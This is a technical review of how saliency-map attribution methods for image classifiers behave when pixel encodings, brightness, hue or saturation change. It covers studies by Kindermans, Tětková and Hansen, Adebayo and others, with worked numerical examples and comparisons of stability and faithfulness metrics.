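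Tan also tried a cross-shaped shift, but moving the baseline did not restore the map. This conflicts with the proof, which handles one input at a time and so allows a different shift for each pixel. If the network fully compensates for the shift, the gradients along the path and the distance from the baseline both stay the same, so Tan's result probably comes from a detail of the implementation.

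Input×Gradient has no baseline to change, so its defenders need another argument. Ancona and colleagues distinguish local attribution, which describes the effect of a small change in an input, from global attribution, which describes how much the input contributed to the output. A method that measures contributions has to depend on the size of the inputs. In their example, someone invests $100,000 at a return of $1.05 per dollar and $1,000 at a return of $10 per dollar. The gradient is higher for the smaller investment, since an extra dollar earns more there. Input×Gradient is higher for the larger one, which produced $105,000 of the $115,000 total.

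That defence works for money because zero dollars means nobody invested anything. But a pixel value of zero can mean black, grey or white, depending on the software.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, argue that some failure of this kind is unavoidable. A ReLU network is linear within small regions of its input space. They want the map to depend only on the weights and bias that apply in a region, not on where in the region the image lies. They call this weak dependence and describe input invariance as a stronger form of it. They prove that no saliency map can always have both weak dependence and completeness, which they define broadly as being able to recover the score from the map and the input. They think Kindermans and colleagues judge global methods by a local standard.

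One of their examples resembles a brightness change. A function of two inputs equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives the inputs (1.5, 1.5) importances of 2.5 and 3.5, and the inputs (4, 4) importances of 10 and 6. Raising both inputs by the same amount reverses their ranking, although the same formula applies at both points. This happens because a larger share of the line from the baseline lies where both inputs are above 1 when the line ends at (4, 4) than when it ends at (1.5, 1.5).

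The difficulty arises because a map has one number per input and none for the bias. In the unit with two inputs, the Input×Gradient values add up to 1.6 in one encoding and 0.6 in the other, and the bias supplies the remaining −0.5 or 0.5. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore give the biases their own scores. The input and bias scores together account for the whole output, but the explanation would still differ between the encodings, because the shift moves importance between the pixels and the bias.

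Testing with an added constant also favours some methods. Kindermans and colleagues acknowledge that gradients would change if the two networks had different weights. Suppose the second file stored the stroke pixel at twice its value and the network compensated by halving its weight. The gradient at that pixel would fall from 2 to 1, while Input×Gradient would still give 1.6. Gradients would therefore fail a test based on such rescaling, and Input×Gradient would pass.

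These objections weaken the claim that a method is wrong whenever it fails the test, but they don't apply when someone brightens a photograph for a network that already ignores added constants. For such a network, $f_1(x-m) = f_1(x)$, so the two networks are the same function. Input×Gradient still changes, as the chain-rule calculation for an added constant showed.

### Normalisation moves the blind spot

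Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the images before computing the maps. If the software subtracts the dataset's average pixel value, both MNIST encodings produce the same numbers and the problem goes away. They add that this works only when the normalisation cancels the exact shift. If someone brightens a single photograph, subtracting a fixed average doesn't remove the extra brightness.

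Normalisation also leaves open which colour ends up at zero. Brocki and Chung (2020), in *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*, studied Rectified Gradients, a method that discards weak signals during backpropagation and multiplies the result by the pixel values. They pasted black squares onto 2,000 of 4,000 photographs and trained a network to tell which photographs had one, which it did with 99.8% accuracy. Nothing else in the photographs indicated which ones had a square, so the network had to be using the squares, but the method gave every pixel inside them an importance of zero. Without the final multiplication, the map marked the squares.

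The next test used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with pixel values from −0.5 to 0.5. Zero is a middle grey on that scale, so the method suppressed grey pixels instead of black ones. This made the maps for great grey owls worse.

This experiment avoids the objection about two different functions, because it uses one network and the researchers know where the evidence is. It tests only one method, but the fault comes from the multiplication, which Input×Gradient also uses.

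### A bright watermark with small pixel values

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. The versions differed in which photographs had a light, translucent logo laid over them. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the logo, so it helped to predict the label. In the balanced version, half of each had it, and in the last version, none had it.

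They measured classification with the AUROC, the probability that a network ranks a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The networks from the confounded setting scored 0.92 on similar photographs but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, so these networks had clearly learned to use the watermark.

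For the maps, the team divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average importance of all pixels in the image. A ratio of 1 means the watermark's pixels are no more important than average. The table shows the results for Integrated Gradients on photographs of cats.

| Training setting | With watermark | Same photographs without it |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 1.89 | 1.11 |
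| Balanced | 1.72 | 1.03 |
| No watermark | 2.44 | 1.17 |

The watermark received the most importance in maps from networks trained without it. Across all three settings, the watermark's presence explained from 45% (Deconvolution) to 67% (LRP-ε) of the variance in relative importance. Whether the network came from the confounded or the balanced setting explained only 2% to 3%. Even simple edge detection, which uses no network, produced a similar rise on watermarked photographs. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect how much a feature stands out in the image, and very little of what the network learned.

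The watermark results don't fully support that conclusion. The networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean photographs and 0.85 on the confounded ones, so the watermark did affect their outputs, and a faithful map should mark it. The balanced networks may also have used it. As the team points out, a network can use watermark pixels to correct for how the logo lightens the fur beneath it. Those pixels carry no information about the label but still affect the calculation. The percentages also need careful interpretation, because the analysis pools photographs with and without the watermark. For Integrated Gradients, the watermark's presence explained 70% of the variance in the confounded and balanced settings combined, which left at most 30% for the difference in training.

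To test the role of pixel values more directly, Clark and colleagues inverted the encoding, so that 0 meant the brightest colour and 1 the darkest, and trained new networks on the converted files. The pictures were the same as before, and the new networks scored within about one point of the earlier ones on a 100-point scale. The watermark was still bright, but its pixels now had small values.

In all three settings, the response reversed with GradientSHAP and LRP-ε, so the watermark now lowered the importance of the area it covered. Integrated Gradients showed the same reversal in the confounded and balanced settings but no visible shift in the third. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ, a variant of LRP that treats positive and negative contributions separately, still gave the watermark extra importance. Because edge detection gives the same result in both encodings, the team infers that Deconvolution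 and LRP-αβ respond mainly to edges, while GradientSHAP and LRP-ε respond mainly to the raw values.

Much of this follows from the arithmetic of Input×Gradient. Inverting the encoding turns $x$ into $1-x$, and if the network compensates exactly, each gradient changes sign. In the unit with two inputs, the products become 0.2 × (−2) = −0.4 and 1 × 1 = 1, the same pair that Kindermans and colleagues' shift produces. If a watermark pixel has a value of 0.9, a lawn pixel has 0.4 and their gradients are equal, Input×Gradient gives the watermark pixel 2.25 times the importance of the lawn pixel. After the inversion the values are 0.1 and 0.6, so the watermark pixel gets only a sixth of the lawn pixel's importance.

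LRP-ε should behave roughly this way because it is equivalent to Input×Gradient in ReLU networks. GradientSHAP used a baseline of zeros in both encodings, which is black in one and white in the other. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes how a baseline hides pixels of its own colour, so a white baseline would tend to hide a pale watermark. Deconvolution doesn't multiply by the pixel values, so its maps shouldn't reverse. LRP-αβ does use the pixel values, but the arithmetic doesn't explain its behaviour.

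Part of the reversal therefore comes from the researchers' choice to keep the baseline at zero when the encoding changed. Converting the baseline along with the images might have prevented it for GradientSHAP and Integrated Gradients. But Clark and colleagues deliberately used the default settings of common software, as many practitioners do, and those practitioners would get opposite maps from two files of the same picture. Some of the difference may also come from training, because the team retrained the networks instead of adjusting them. They judged the reversals by comparing histograms and report no figures for their size.

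### The lightness channel

Clark and colleagues also changed the brightness of whole photographs. They took 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and converted them to HLS. The networks received hue, lightness and saturation as their three input channels, each scaled from 0 to 1.

The team then adjusted the lightness values in every photograph to follow one of three beta distributions, with averages of one third for dark images, one half for normal images and two thirds for bright ones. In the baseline setting, every training image had normal lightness. In the confounded setting, the team darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. In the balanced setting, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. The table gives the AUROC for each combination of training and test images.

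| Training setting | Confounded test images | Balanced test images | Baseline test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Baseline | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The confounded networks had learned to associate darkness with animals and brightness with vehicles, and they performed poorly when that association no longer held. The balanced networks performed about equally well on all three sets.

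For each image, the researchers compared the importance of the lightness channel with the average importance of the three channels. With every method except Deconvolution, lightness became more important in bright images and less important in dark ones in every training setting. The gap was wider for the confounded networks, especially with LRP-αβ, so training had some influence. Deconvolution showed no noticeable difference for the balanced and baseline networks. For the confounded networks, it gave lightness slightly more importance in both dark and bright images than in normal ones. This fits what those networks had learned, since both extremes helped them identify the class.

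A method that multiplies by the input can produce the main pattern even when the network's behaviour doesn't change. Suppose a pixel has a hue of 0.3 and a saturation of 0.4, and the gradient is 1 for all three channels. If lightness rises from one third to two thirds, its share of the Input×Gradient total rises from 32% to 49%. The zero point can also be arbitrary. Hue is an angle, so a red stored as 0 is almost the same colour as a red stored as 0.99, but Input×Gradient gives the first red's hue no importance, whatever its gradient.

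The measure is each channel's share of the total importance, summed over the whole image, so it doesn't show where in the image that importance falls. In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, lightness could gain importance at every pixel while the merged heatmap kept the same pattern. The heatmap could also move from the dog to the lawn without changing the lightness channel's share. The study is therefore good evidence that most of these methods depend on the size of the input values, but weak evidence that brightening a photograph moves the heatmap.

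Darkening and brightening change the picture itself, whereas the inverted encoding does not. The network may respond to the new lightness, and the averages include every test image, even those whose predicted class changed. Some of the change in importance may therefore be correct, particularly for the confounded networks, which would be expected to treat a dark photograph differently from a bright one.

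## Brightness, hue and saturation shifts on ImageNet classifiers

Tětková and Hansen changed the brightness, hue and saturation of ImageNet photographs step by step and measured how much each saliency map differed from the map of the original. Their study is the most direct test of all three colour changes. They tested a ResNet50, a VGG16 and a small EfficientNetV2, three convolutional networks in common use when they published the study in 2023. They did not test vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

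### Photographs, methods and settings

They drew 500 photographs at random from across ImageNet's classes and analysed those that the network classified correctly before any edit. This left 391 for the main network, a ResNet50 trained with strong data augmentation. The scores below are for that network, but the other two showed similar tendencies.

The eight attribution methods were Gradients, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, Deconvolution and three LRP composites. The settings ran from −95 to 95 for brightness, −30 to 30 for hue and −70 to 70 for saturation. Tětková and Hansen chose these ranges so that the average probability of the correct class fell by at least 10% at one end. They divided each range into equal steps and made one edited copy of every photograph at each step.

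The table shows how the brownish orange pixel (200, 100, 50) changes at the ends of the ranges. The hue settings rotate its hue by 42° in either direction.

| Colour change | Lowest setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, adding to every channel | (105, 5, 0) | (255, 195, 145) |
| Brightness, adding to the value in HSV | (105, 53, 26) | (255, 128, 64) |
| Hue | (200, 50, 105) | (195, 200, 50) |
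| Saturation | (200, 137, 105) | (200, 67, 0) |

The orange turns crimson at one end of the hue range and yellow-green at the other. Brightness has two rows because imgaug picks the colour model at random by default, so neighbouring steps for the same photograph may come from different operations.

### From two curves to one score

For each photograph, Tětková and Hansen plot two curves against the setting. The correlation curve shows the correlation between the maps of the edited copy and the original, so it equals 1 at a setting of zero. The probability curve shows the classifier's probability for the correct class. To make the curves comparable, they shift the probability curve up so that it also equals 1 at zero.

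They then take the area under each curve as a share of the largest area possible, which is the curve's average height over the range. The score $S$ is the ratio of the two areas:

$$S = \frac{\frac{1}{N-M}\int_M^N r(t)\,dt}{\frac{1}{N-M}\int_M^N \big(p(t)+1-p(0)\big)\,dt}$$

Here $r(t)$ is the correlation at setting $t$, $p(t)$ is the probability, and $M$ and $N$ are the ends of the range.

Suppose the classifier gives a photograph of a dog a probability of 0.80 and both curves are straight between the settings in this table.

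| Brightness setting | Dog probability | Shifted probability | Correlation of the maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| −95 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 95 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Average height of the curve | | 0.925 | 0.70 |

The score is 0.70/0.925, or about 0.76. A score below 1 means that the map changed more than the probability did. If the correlations at the two ends were 0.90 and 0.94 instead, their curve would have an average height of 0.96 and the score would be 1.04. A map can therefore change and still score above 1, as long as it changes less than the probability does.

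The number 1 is an imperfect dividing line because this measure can make predictions look more stable than they are. A correlation can fall to zero or below, but a class that starts with a probability of 0.4 can lose only 0.4, so its shifted curve never drops below 0.6, even if the prediction collapses completely. Label smoothing during training adds to this bias by discouraging probabilities close to 1. The bias weakens the general conclusion that maps are less stable than predictions, but it matters much less for comparisons between methods, because all eight share the same probability curve for a given photograph.

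Tětková and Hansen also calculated the score using the overlap between the 1,000 most important pixels in each map instead of the correlation. In a 224 by 224 photograph, these are the top 2% of pixels, and two unrelated maps would share about 20 of them by chance. This version compares only the brightest spots of the heatmaps, which may be closer to what a user notices.

### Scores for the eight methods

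The table gives the correlation version of $S$. The last column is for rotations of up to 18 degrees in either direction. The standard error of each score is at most 0.007.

| Method | Brightness | Hue | Saturation | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.468 | 0.442 | 0.354 | 0.127 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.330 | 0.443 | 0.343 | 0.126 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.478 | 0.636 | 0.546 | 0.209 |
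| Guided Backpropagation | 1.005 | 1.028 | 0.994 | 0.819 |
| Deconvolution | 0.975 | 1.014 | 0.975 | 0.434 |
| LRP, EpsilonPlusFlat | 0.923 | 1.053 | 1.038 | 0.796 |
| LRP, EpsilonGammaBox | 0.632 | 0.856 | 0.832 | 0.480 |
| LRP, EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat | 0.662 | 1.006 | 0.972 | 0.691 |

The scores can be turned back into rough correlations. No correlation exceeds 1, so a hue score of 1.053 is possible only if the area under the probability curve was typically about 0.95 or less. Across the hue range, including settings near zero, the Gradients maps must then have had an average correlation with the originals of little more than 0.4, which is too low to call them the same explanation.

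Every method did better under the colour changes than under rotation, although the researchers had matched the ranges by their effect on the probability. Part of the gap may come from rotating the original map by a few degrees for the comparison, which requires estimating values between its pixels and so smooths it. In a finely speckled map, this smoothing alone lowers the correlation.

Tětková and Hansen were most surprised by how much the methods differed. One method scored 0.35 and another 1.04, even though all eight explained the same network on the same edited photographs. A change in the network's evidence can't by itself account for that gap.

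### Why Input×Gradient loses ground only on brightness

Gradients and Input×Gradient have almost identical scores for hue and rotation, and differ by only 0.011 for saturation. For brightness, Input×Gradient scores 0.330, which is 29% lower than the 0.468 for Gradients.

The chain rule predicts this pattern for a model whose output doesn't change when a constant is added to its input, because the constant shifts importance between pixels in Input×Gradient but not in Gradients. Multiplying brightness by a factor has a similar effect because it also adds a constant to the normalised pixel values. Hue and saturation changes add only a very small constant after normalisation, because they barely affect greys and the average colour of ImageNet photographs is close to grey.

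An added constant should also harm Integrated Gradients, because the software the team used keeps the baseline fixed by default. The results fit this prediction. Integrated Gradients beats Gradients by about 0.19 for both hue and saturation, but by only 0.01 for brightness.

The LRP scores point to another cause, however. The EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat composite doesn't multiply by the pixel values when it spreads relevance over the first layer's inputs, yet its score still drops from 1.006 for hue to 0.662 for brightness. Brightness changes must therefore disturb the maps in another way too, perhaps by clipping bright areas or by changing which units deep in the network are active. The low Gradients scores also show that the network is far from the invariant model in the theory. The gap between Gradients and Input×Gradient is suggestive, but a proper test would need a network that is exactly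 invariant to added constants.

### Training with stronger augmentation

If colour changes disrupt the maps because the network has rarely seen such changes, training on edited photographs should reduce the disruption. To test this, Tětková and Hansen trained each network twice from scratch, with TrivialAugment in the full version and without it in the limited version. TrivialAugment applies one randomly chosen edit of random strength to every training photograph. In PyTorch's implementation, the possible edits include brightness and saturation changes but not hue shifts.

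The ResNet50 trained with TrivialAugment and the one trained without it had nearly the same stability scores, and the researchers conclude that data augmentation does not reduce the problem. The two networks also had similar accuracies, 80.3% with TrivialAugment and 79.9% without it.

The two versions were trained more similarly than one might expect from their names. The published training command for both uses random cropping, mirroring and erasing, blends pairs of photographs, and pastes parts of one photograph onto another, so both networks learned from heavily altered images. Also, because $S$ is a ratio, it would not change if training made the maps and the probabilities steadier by the same proportion. The result is good evidence that adding TrivialAugment to an already strong recipe doesn't make maps steadier relative to predictions. It is weaker evidence about a network trained with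 no augmentation at all.

### Noisy gradients and positive contributions

A pixel affects the class score through a huge number of paths in the network, some of which raise the score while others lower it. The gradient is the sum of these effects. If four paths contribute +3, −2, +2 and −2, the gradient is 1. If a slight hue shift then switches off one ReLU on the +2 path, the gradient becomes −1. The score may hardly change, because other pixels' effects change in the opposite direction.

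*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber et al., 2022) describes the gradients of ReLU networks as statistically similar to noise. This makes Input×Gradient noisy too. Integrated Gradients is less noisy because it averages many gradients along the line from the baseline to the input, which explains its higher scores for hue and saturation.

The LRP composites avoid much of the cancelling by treating positive and negative contributions differently in the convolutional layers. EpsilonPlusFlat passes relevance only through the positive contributions. EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat divides twice the incoming relevance among the positive contributions and subtracts the original amount across the negative ones. EpsilonGammaBox uses both but increases the positive weights by a quarter.

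Suppose a unit with relevance 6 receives contributions of 3, 1 and −3 from the layer below, and a colour change then shifts the −3 to −3.5. The table shows the relevance each rule passes down.

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 18, 6, −18 | 36, 12, −42 |
| Positive weights increased by a quarter | 11.25, 3.75, −9 | 15, 5, −14 |
| Positive share doubled, negative share subtracted | 9, 3, −6 | 9, 3, −6 |
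| Positive contributions only | 4.5, 1.5, 0 | 4.5, 1.5, 0 |

The basic rule divides by the sum of the contributions, which falls from only 1 to 0.5, so a small shift doubles the relevance of the positive inputs. A change in a positive contribution would affect all four rules, but the basic one most. The composites rank in the same order in the experiment as in the table, with EpsilonGammaBox the least steady and EpsilonPlusFlat the steadiest under all three colour changes. The rule with increased positive weights falls between the extremes and, as *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) notes, converges to the positive-only rule as the increase grows.

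This steadiness has a drawback. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) treats the backward pass as a product of matrices, one per layer, and finds that under such rules the product approaches a matrix of rank 1. A rank-1 matrix produces the same pattern from any starting relevance, apart from the pattern's overall size.

To see why, suppose each layer has two units, and each unit sends 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other one. If all the relevance starts on the left, the left unit's share is 60% after one layer, 52% after two and 50.4% after three. If it all starts on the right, the left unit's share after three layers is 49.6%, so the map hardly depends on where the relevance started. With mixed signs, the differences may not shrink like this. Convergence also occurred with the commonly used settings of EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat, and it was still considerable on a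 ResNet-50 when negative contributions had a much larger share.

An LRP map may therefore stay the same after a hue shift partly because it barely depends on what the later layers do. If those layers switched from using an apple's redness to using its outline, the map might not show the change.

### How Guided Backpropagation redraws the photograph

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proves that Guided Backpropagation can recover the input image from a small, untrained convolutional network with random weights and many filters.

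Each filter in the first layer compares its weights with a patch of the image, and its ReLU passes the result on only if it is positive. The filters that stay active therefore resemble the patch more than they resemble its negative. During the backward pass, Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals, so it adds up the active filters using only positive coefficients. Their random differences average out, leaving approximately the patch. This happens at every patch, whichever class score is being explained. For 3 by 3 pixel filters with three colour channels, about 1,000 filters are enough to keep the estimation error below 0.1.

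The true gradient gives the active filters both positive and negative weights, so their sum is noise. Deconvolution also produces noise in this small network, because it ignores which filters were active. When Nie and colleagues added max-pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each small window, Deconvolution also recovered the picture. Max-pooling tends to select active filters, so the backward pass again favours filters that resemble the patch.

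Small filters also matter. Even 70,000 hidden units that each took the whole image as input produced a worse picture than 64 small convolutional filters.

In a trained network, the recovery is only partial. Early layers learn to respond to edges and then to more specific patterns, and patches without these features disappear from the map. This filtering depends on training, but very little on the class. When Nie and colleagues randomized the weights of the last, densely connected layers of a trained VGG-16, the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution maps still showed the panda. On 10,000 ImageNet photographs, switching to another class at random changed the gradient maps much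 more than the maps from the other two methods.

A method that redraws edges will look stable under most colour changes, since most of the edges remain. Measuring stability by correlation adds to this advantage. Correlation doesn't change when a constant is added to every pixel or every pixel is multiplied by a positive factor, so a procedure that returned the photograph as its own "map" would get a perfect correlation after either kind of brightness change, as long as no pixel values were clipped. Scores of about 1 for Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution are therefore poor evidence that the network used the same parts of the image before and after.

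Deconvolution drops to 0.434 under rotation while Guided Backpropagation stays at 0.819, and image recovery alone doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that Deconvolution maps contain texture-like artefacts. If these artefacts follow the network's fixed grid of windows, they would stay in place when the colours change but would not turn with the photograph.

### Blacking out the most important pixels

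Tětková and Hansen wanted methods that were faithful as well as stable, so they also ran a pixel-flipping test. They blacked out each photograph's pixels in order of importance, up to 20% of the image, and divided the class probability at each step by the original probability. The score is the share of the graph above the resulting curve. If the ratio falls in a straight line from 1 to 0.2, the score is 0.4. A higher score means that the class probability falls sooner when pixels are removed in the map's order. For comparison, they also blacked out pixels in random order.

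All three LRP composites did well on both stability and pixel flipping. Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution scored lower on pixel flipping than the other methods, which fits the account that they partially recover the image. The gradient methods produced unstable maps but still scored higher than those two.

Binder and colleagues obtained a different ranking of explanation methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches, each 8 or 15 pixels wide, with the same patches from a blurred copy. Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants substantially outperformed Gradients, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients.

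The results probably differ because the two teams damaged the photographs in different ways. The top pixels of a noisy map are scattered, so blacking them out covers the picture in specks, which can disrupt a network's prediction even where the pixels held no evidence for it. Averaging the map over patches removes much of that noise, and blurring a patch keeps its overall colour. Blacking out also has no effect on a pixel that is already black. Guided Backpropagation's poor result therefore depends on the test, while LRP did well on both. Several members of Binder's team helped develop LRP, but possible bias is less of a concern because their results for it agree with Tětková and Hansen's.

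### Maps from networks with random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, developed the best-known test of whether a saliency map depends on the model. They replaced a trained network's weights with random values in stages, from the output back towards the image, and recomputed the map at each stage. If the map stays the same, it can't explain anything the network learned.

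Gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps did not change, however many layers the researchers randomised. Its maps also looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

The results for Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the map values. In an ImageNet network, the outline of a bird remained visible in both methods' maps after the team had randomised many layers. The old and new maps still correlated when the team ignored the signs, but with signs the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The outline came from multiplying by the pixel values, which also caused the problem in the brightness results.

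Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks to memorise shuffled labels. The networks were more than 95% accurate on the training images but no better than chance on new ones. The Guided Backpropagation map for such a network still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence, and a user could easily have mistaken it for a sensible explanation.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images can produce this failure. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a correct map should mark it. A map from a random network that responds to any pen stroke might mark it too. In that case, the similarity between the two maps is not evidence against the method.

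They designed tasks in which the trained network had to ignore something visible. In one, each image showed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation marked both halves for a random network and for a network not trained on the task. After training on the task, it marked only the espresso, so the method does depend on the model.

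This result is compatible with the theory of image recovery. Training on the pairs could teach the convolutional layers to stop passing on patterns from baboons, and a partial recovery of the image would then leave the baboon out. Guided Backpropagation may show which patterns those layers pass on, but not which ones matter for a particular class. After a colour change, its map could show that the network no longer detects a faint edge, but not that the network has stopped relying on an edge it still detects.

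Binder and colleagues criticise the test in a different way. Adebayo's team measured similarity partly with SSIM, an index that compares two images patch by patch. One of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so the index is close to zero and the method passes easily. A random number generator would pass.

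They also show that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't either, so the lake stays unimportant. Strong activations also tend to remain important. If every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a positive sum under random weights. In a ResNet, skip connections also carry signals past some layers unchanged. Randomising one such layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, so there was little reason for the explanation to change.

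For these reasons, Binder and colleagues accept the test as a check of whether a method depends on the model at all, but not as a way to rank methods. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) tries to repair the test. One version averages over noisy copies to reduce the effect of noise on the result. Another avoids similarity measures and checks whether the map becomes more complex when the weights are randomized.

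The dispute matters for colour changes because noise makes a map look responsive to the model when the weights change, but unstable when the colours change. Gradients passes the randomisation test and has some of the lowest scores for colour, while Guided Backpropagation does the reverse. Neither test alone shows which method better describes the network. LRP also does poorly on the randomisation test, but its results on both removal tests make it the best-supported of the steady methods here.

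### Limits of the averages

Colour may be evidence for some of the classes. In work on images of grain, Tětková studied a network that detects the disease pink fusarium, and a hue shift could remove the pink it is named for. ImageNet has milder cases, such as fruit and birds. The 391 photographs are drawn from 1,000 classes, so most classes have one photograph or none, which is too few to tell from the scores whether maps change more for classes that depend on colour.

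The hue scores could also depend on how the three channels are combined, since keeping them separate lowers the correlation even for a perfectly invariant network. Tětková's work on grain lists merging the channels among the choices that strongly affect an explanation.

Each score averages over all the settings, and the table then averages over photographs. If a method's maps were perfectly stable for 19 photographs but had an average correlation of 0.4 for the twentieth, its overall correlation would still be 0.97. A small standard error shows that the experiment measured the average precisely, not that individual photographs have similar scores.

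The network was also not invariant at the ends of the ranges. The 10% fall in probability could mean that every photograph lost a little, or that one in ten lost all of its probability and the rest lost none. If the network no longer recognises the object in a photograph, a faithful map would be expected to change. Tětková and Hansen required a correct classification only for the original photograph, so edited copies with a new top class could still count towards the scores.

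## Comparing maps only where the prediction holds

Daroya and colleagues show a photograph of a flamingo that a ResNet50 classifies correctly. After one edit, the prediction is unchanged and the Grad-CAM map stays much the same. After another, the prediction becomes "ibis" and the map changes. That change in the map is not evidence against Grad-CAM, because the two maps explain different predictions. Tětková and Hansen's ImageNet scores could include such pairs of maps. Other researchers exclude them by comparing maps only when the edit doesn't change the prediction.

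This filter doesn't ensure that the network used the same evidence, as the apple with two cues showed, and it also changes which photographs are included in the average. Suppose a network recognises the objects in 60 of 100 photographs by shape and in the other 40 by colour. After a slight saturation change, all 100 keep their predicted class. The maps have an average similarity of 0.8 in the first group and 0.4 in the second, so the overall average is 0.64. A stronger change lowers the similarity in the first group to 0.7 and makes the network misclassify the whole second group, which the filter then removes. The average rises to 0.70, although no map became more stable. Researchers who use the filter therefore need to report how many pairs passed it.

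### COSE and the map that never changes

Even with the filter, the procedure that draws the same disc on every photograph gets a perfect score for stability. Daroya and colleagues guard against this by also scoring the pairs that the filter removes. Their consistency score is the average similarity of the two maps when the predicted class $f$ stays the same, and their sensitivity score is the average dissimilarity when it changes:

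$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{f(x)=f(t(x))}\mathrm{SSIM}\big(e(x),e(t(x))\big)$$

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{f(x)\neq f(t(x))}\Big(1-\mathrm{SSIM}\big(e(x),e(t(x))\big)\Big)$$

$N$ and $M$ are the numbers of pairs, and SSIM is the patch-by-patch similarity index that Adebayo and colleagues used. For geometric edits, the researchers first undid the edit on the new map. The sensitivity score also includes pairs in which the image stays the same but the network changes. For these, they saved copies of each network during training and compared the maps from the half-trained and finished versions on images that the two classified differently.

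COSE, short for COnsistency-SEnsitivity, is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

$$\text{COSE} = \frac{2\cdot\text{consistency}\cdot\text{sensitivity}}{\text{consistency}+\text{sensitivity}}$$

Suppose four edited photographs keep their class, with similarities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and two change class, with similarities of 0.5 and 0.3. Consistency is the average of the first four similarities, 0.75. Sensitivity is the average of 0.5 and 0.7, which is 0.6. COSE is then 67%. The disc has a consistency of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, so its COSE is 0.

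A method whose maps are equally similar whether or not the class changes is a useful reference point. If that similarity is $s$, the method's consistency is $s$ and its sensitivity is $1-s$, so its COSE is $2s(1-s)$, which is at most 50%.

Daroya and colleagues tested seven methods on two convolutional network designs (ResNet50 and ConvNeXt) and two transformer designs (ViT-B/16 and Swin-T). They trained each design from two starting points, one with labelled images and one without labels. The five datasets contained small pictures of everyday objects (CIFAR-10), larger photographs of objects (Caltech 101), birds (CUB200), flowers (Oxford 102) and satellite images (EuroSAT).

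| Method | Overall COSE |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 64.66% |
| BlurIG (Integrated Gradients along a path of blurred copies) | 63.23% |
| Integrated Gradients | 61.33% |
| LIME | 60.11% |
| SmoothGrad | 57.94% |
| Guided IG (Integrated Gradients along an adaptive path) | 54.73% |
| Grad-CAM++ (Grad-CAM with second-order gradients) | 54.59% |

Grad-CAM had the highest score in 65% of network-dataset combinations. Its overall lead over BlurIG is small, and the two lowest-scoring methods are less than five points above 50%. A method that scores above 50% may still not be tracking the prediction. Strong edits disturb maps more and also change more predictions, so a method that reacted only to edit strength would also score above 50%.

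These results are seriously limited as evidence about colour changes, because the scores pool brightness and colour with contrast, equalisation, blur, smoothness and sharpness, as well as with rotations, shifts and reflections. The edits come from TrivialAugment, so they apparently don't include hue changes.

The paper is also unclear about what happens as the colour changes get stronger. According to its text, consistency falls and sensitivity rises, mostly for photometric edits. According to the caption of the accompanying figure, sensitivity falls and "fidelity", apparently another word for consistency, rises. The text is more plausible, since stronger edits usually disturb maps more. But the caption isn't necessarily wrong, because the example with 100 photographs shows that the filter alone can make consistency rise.

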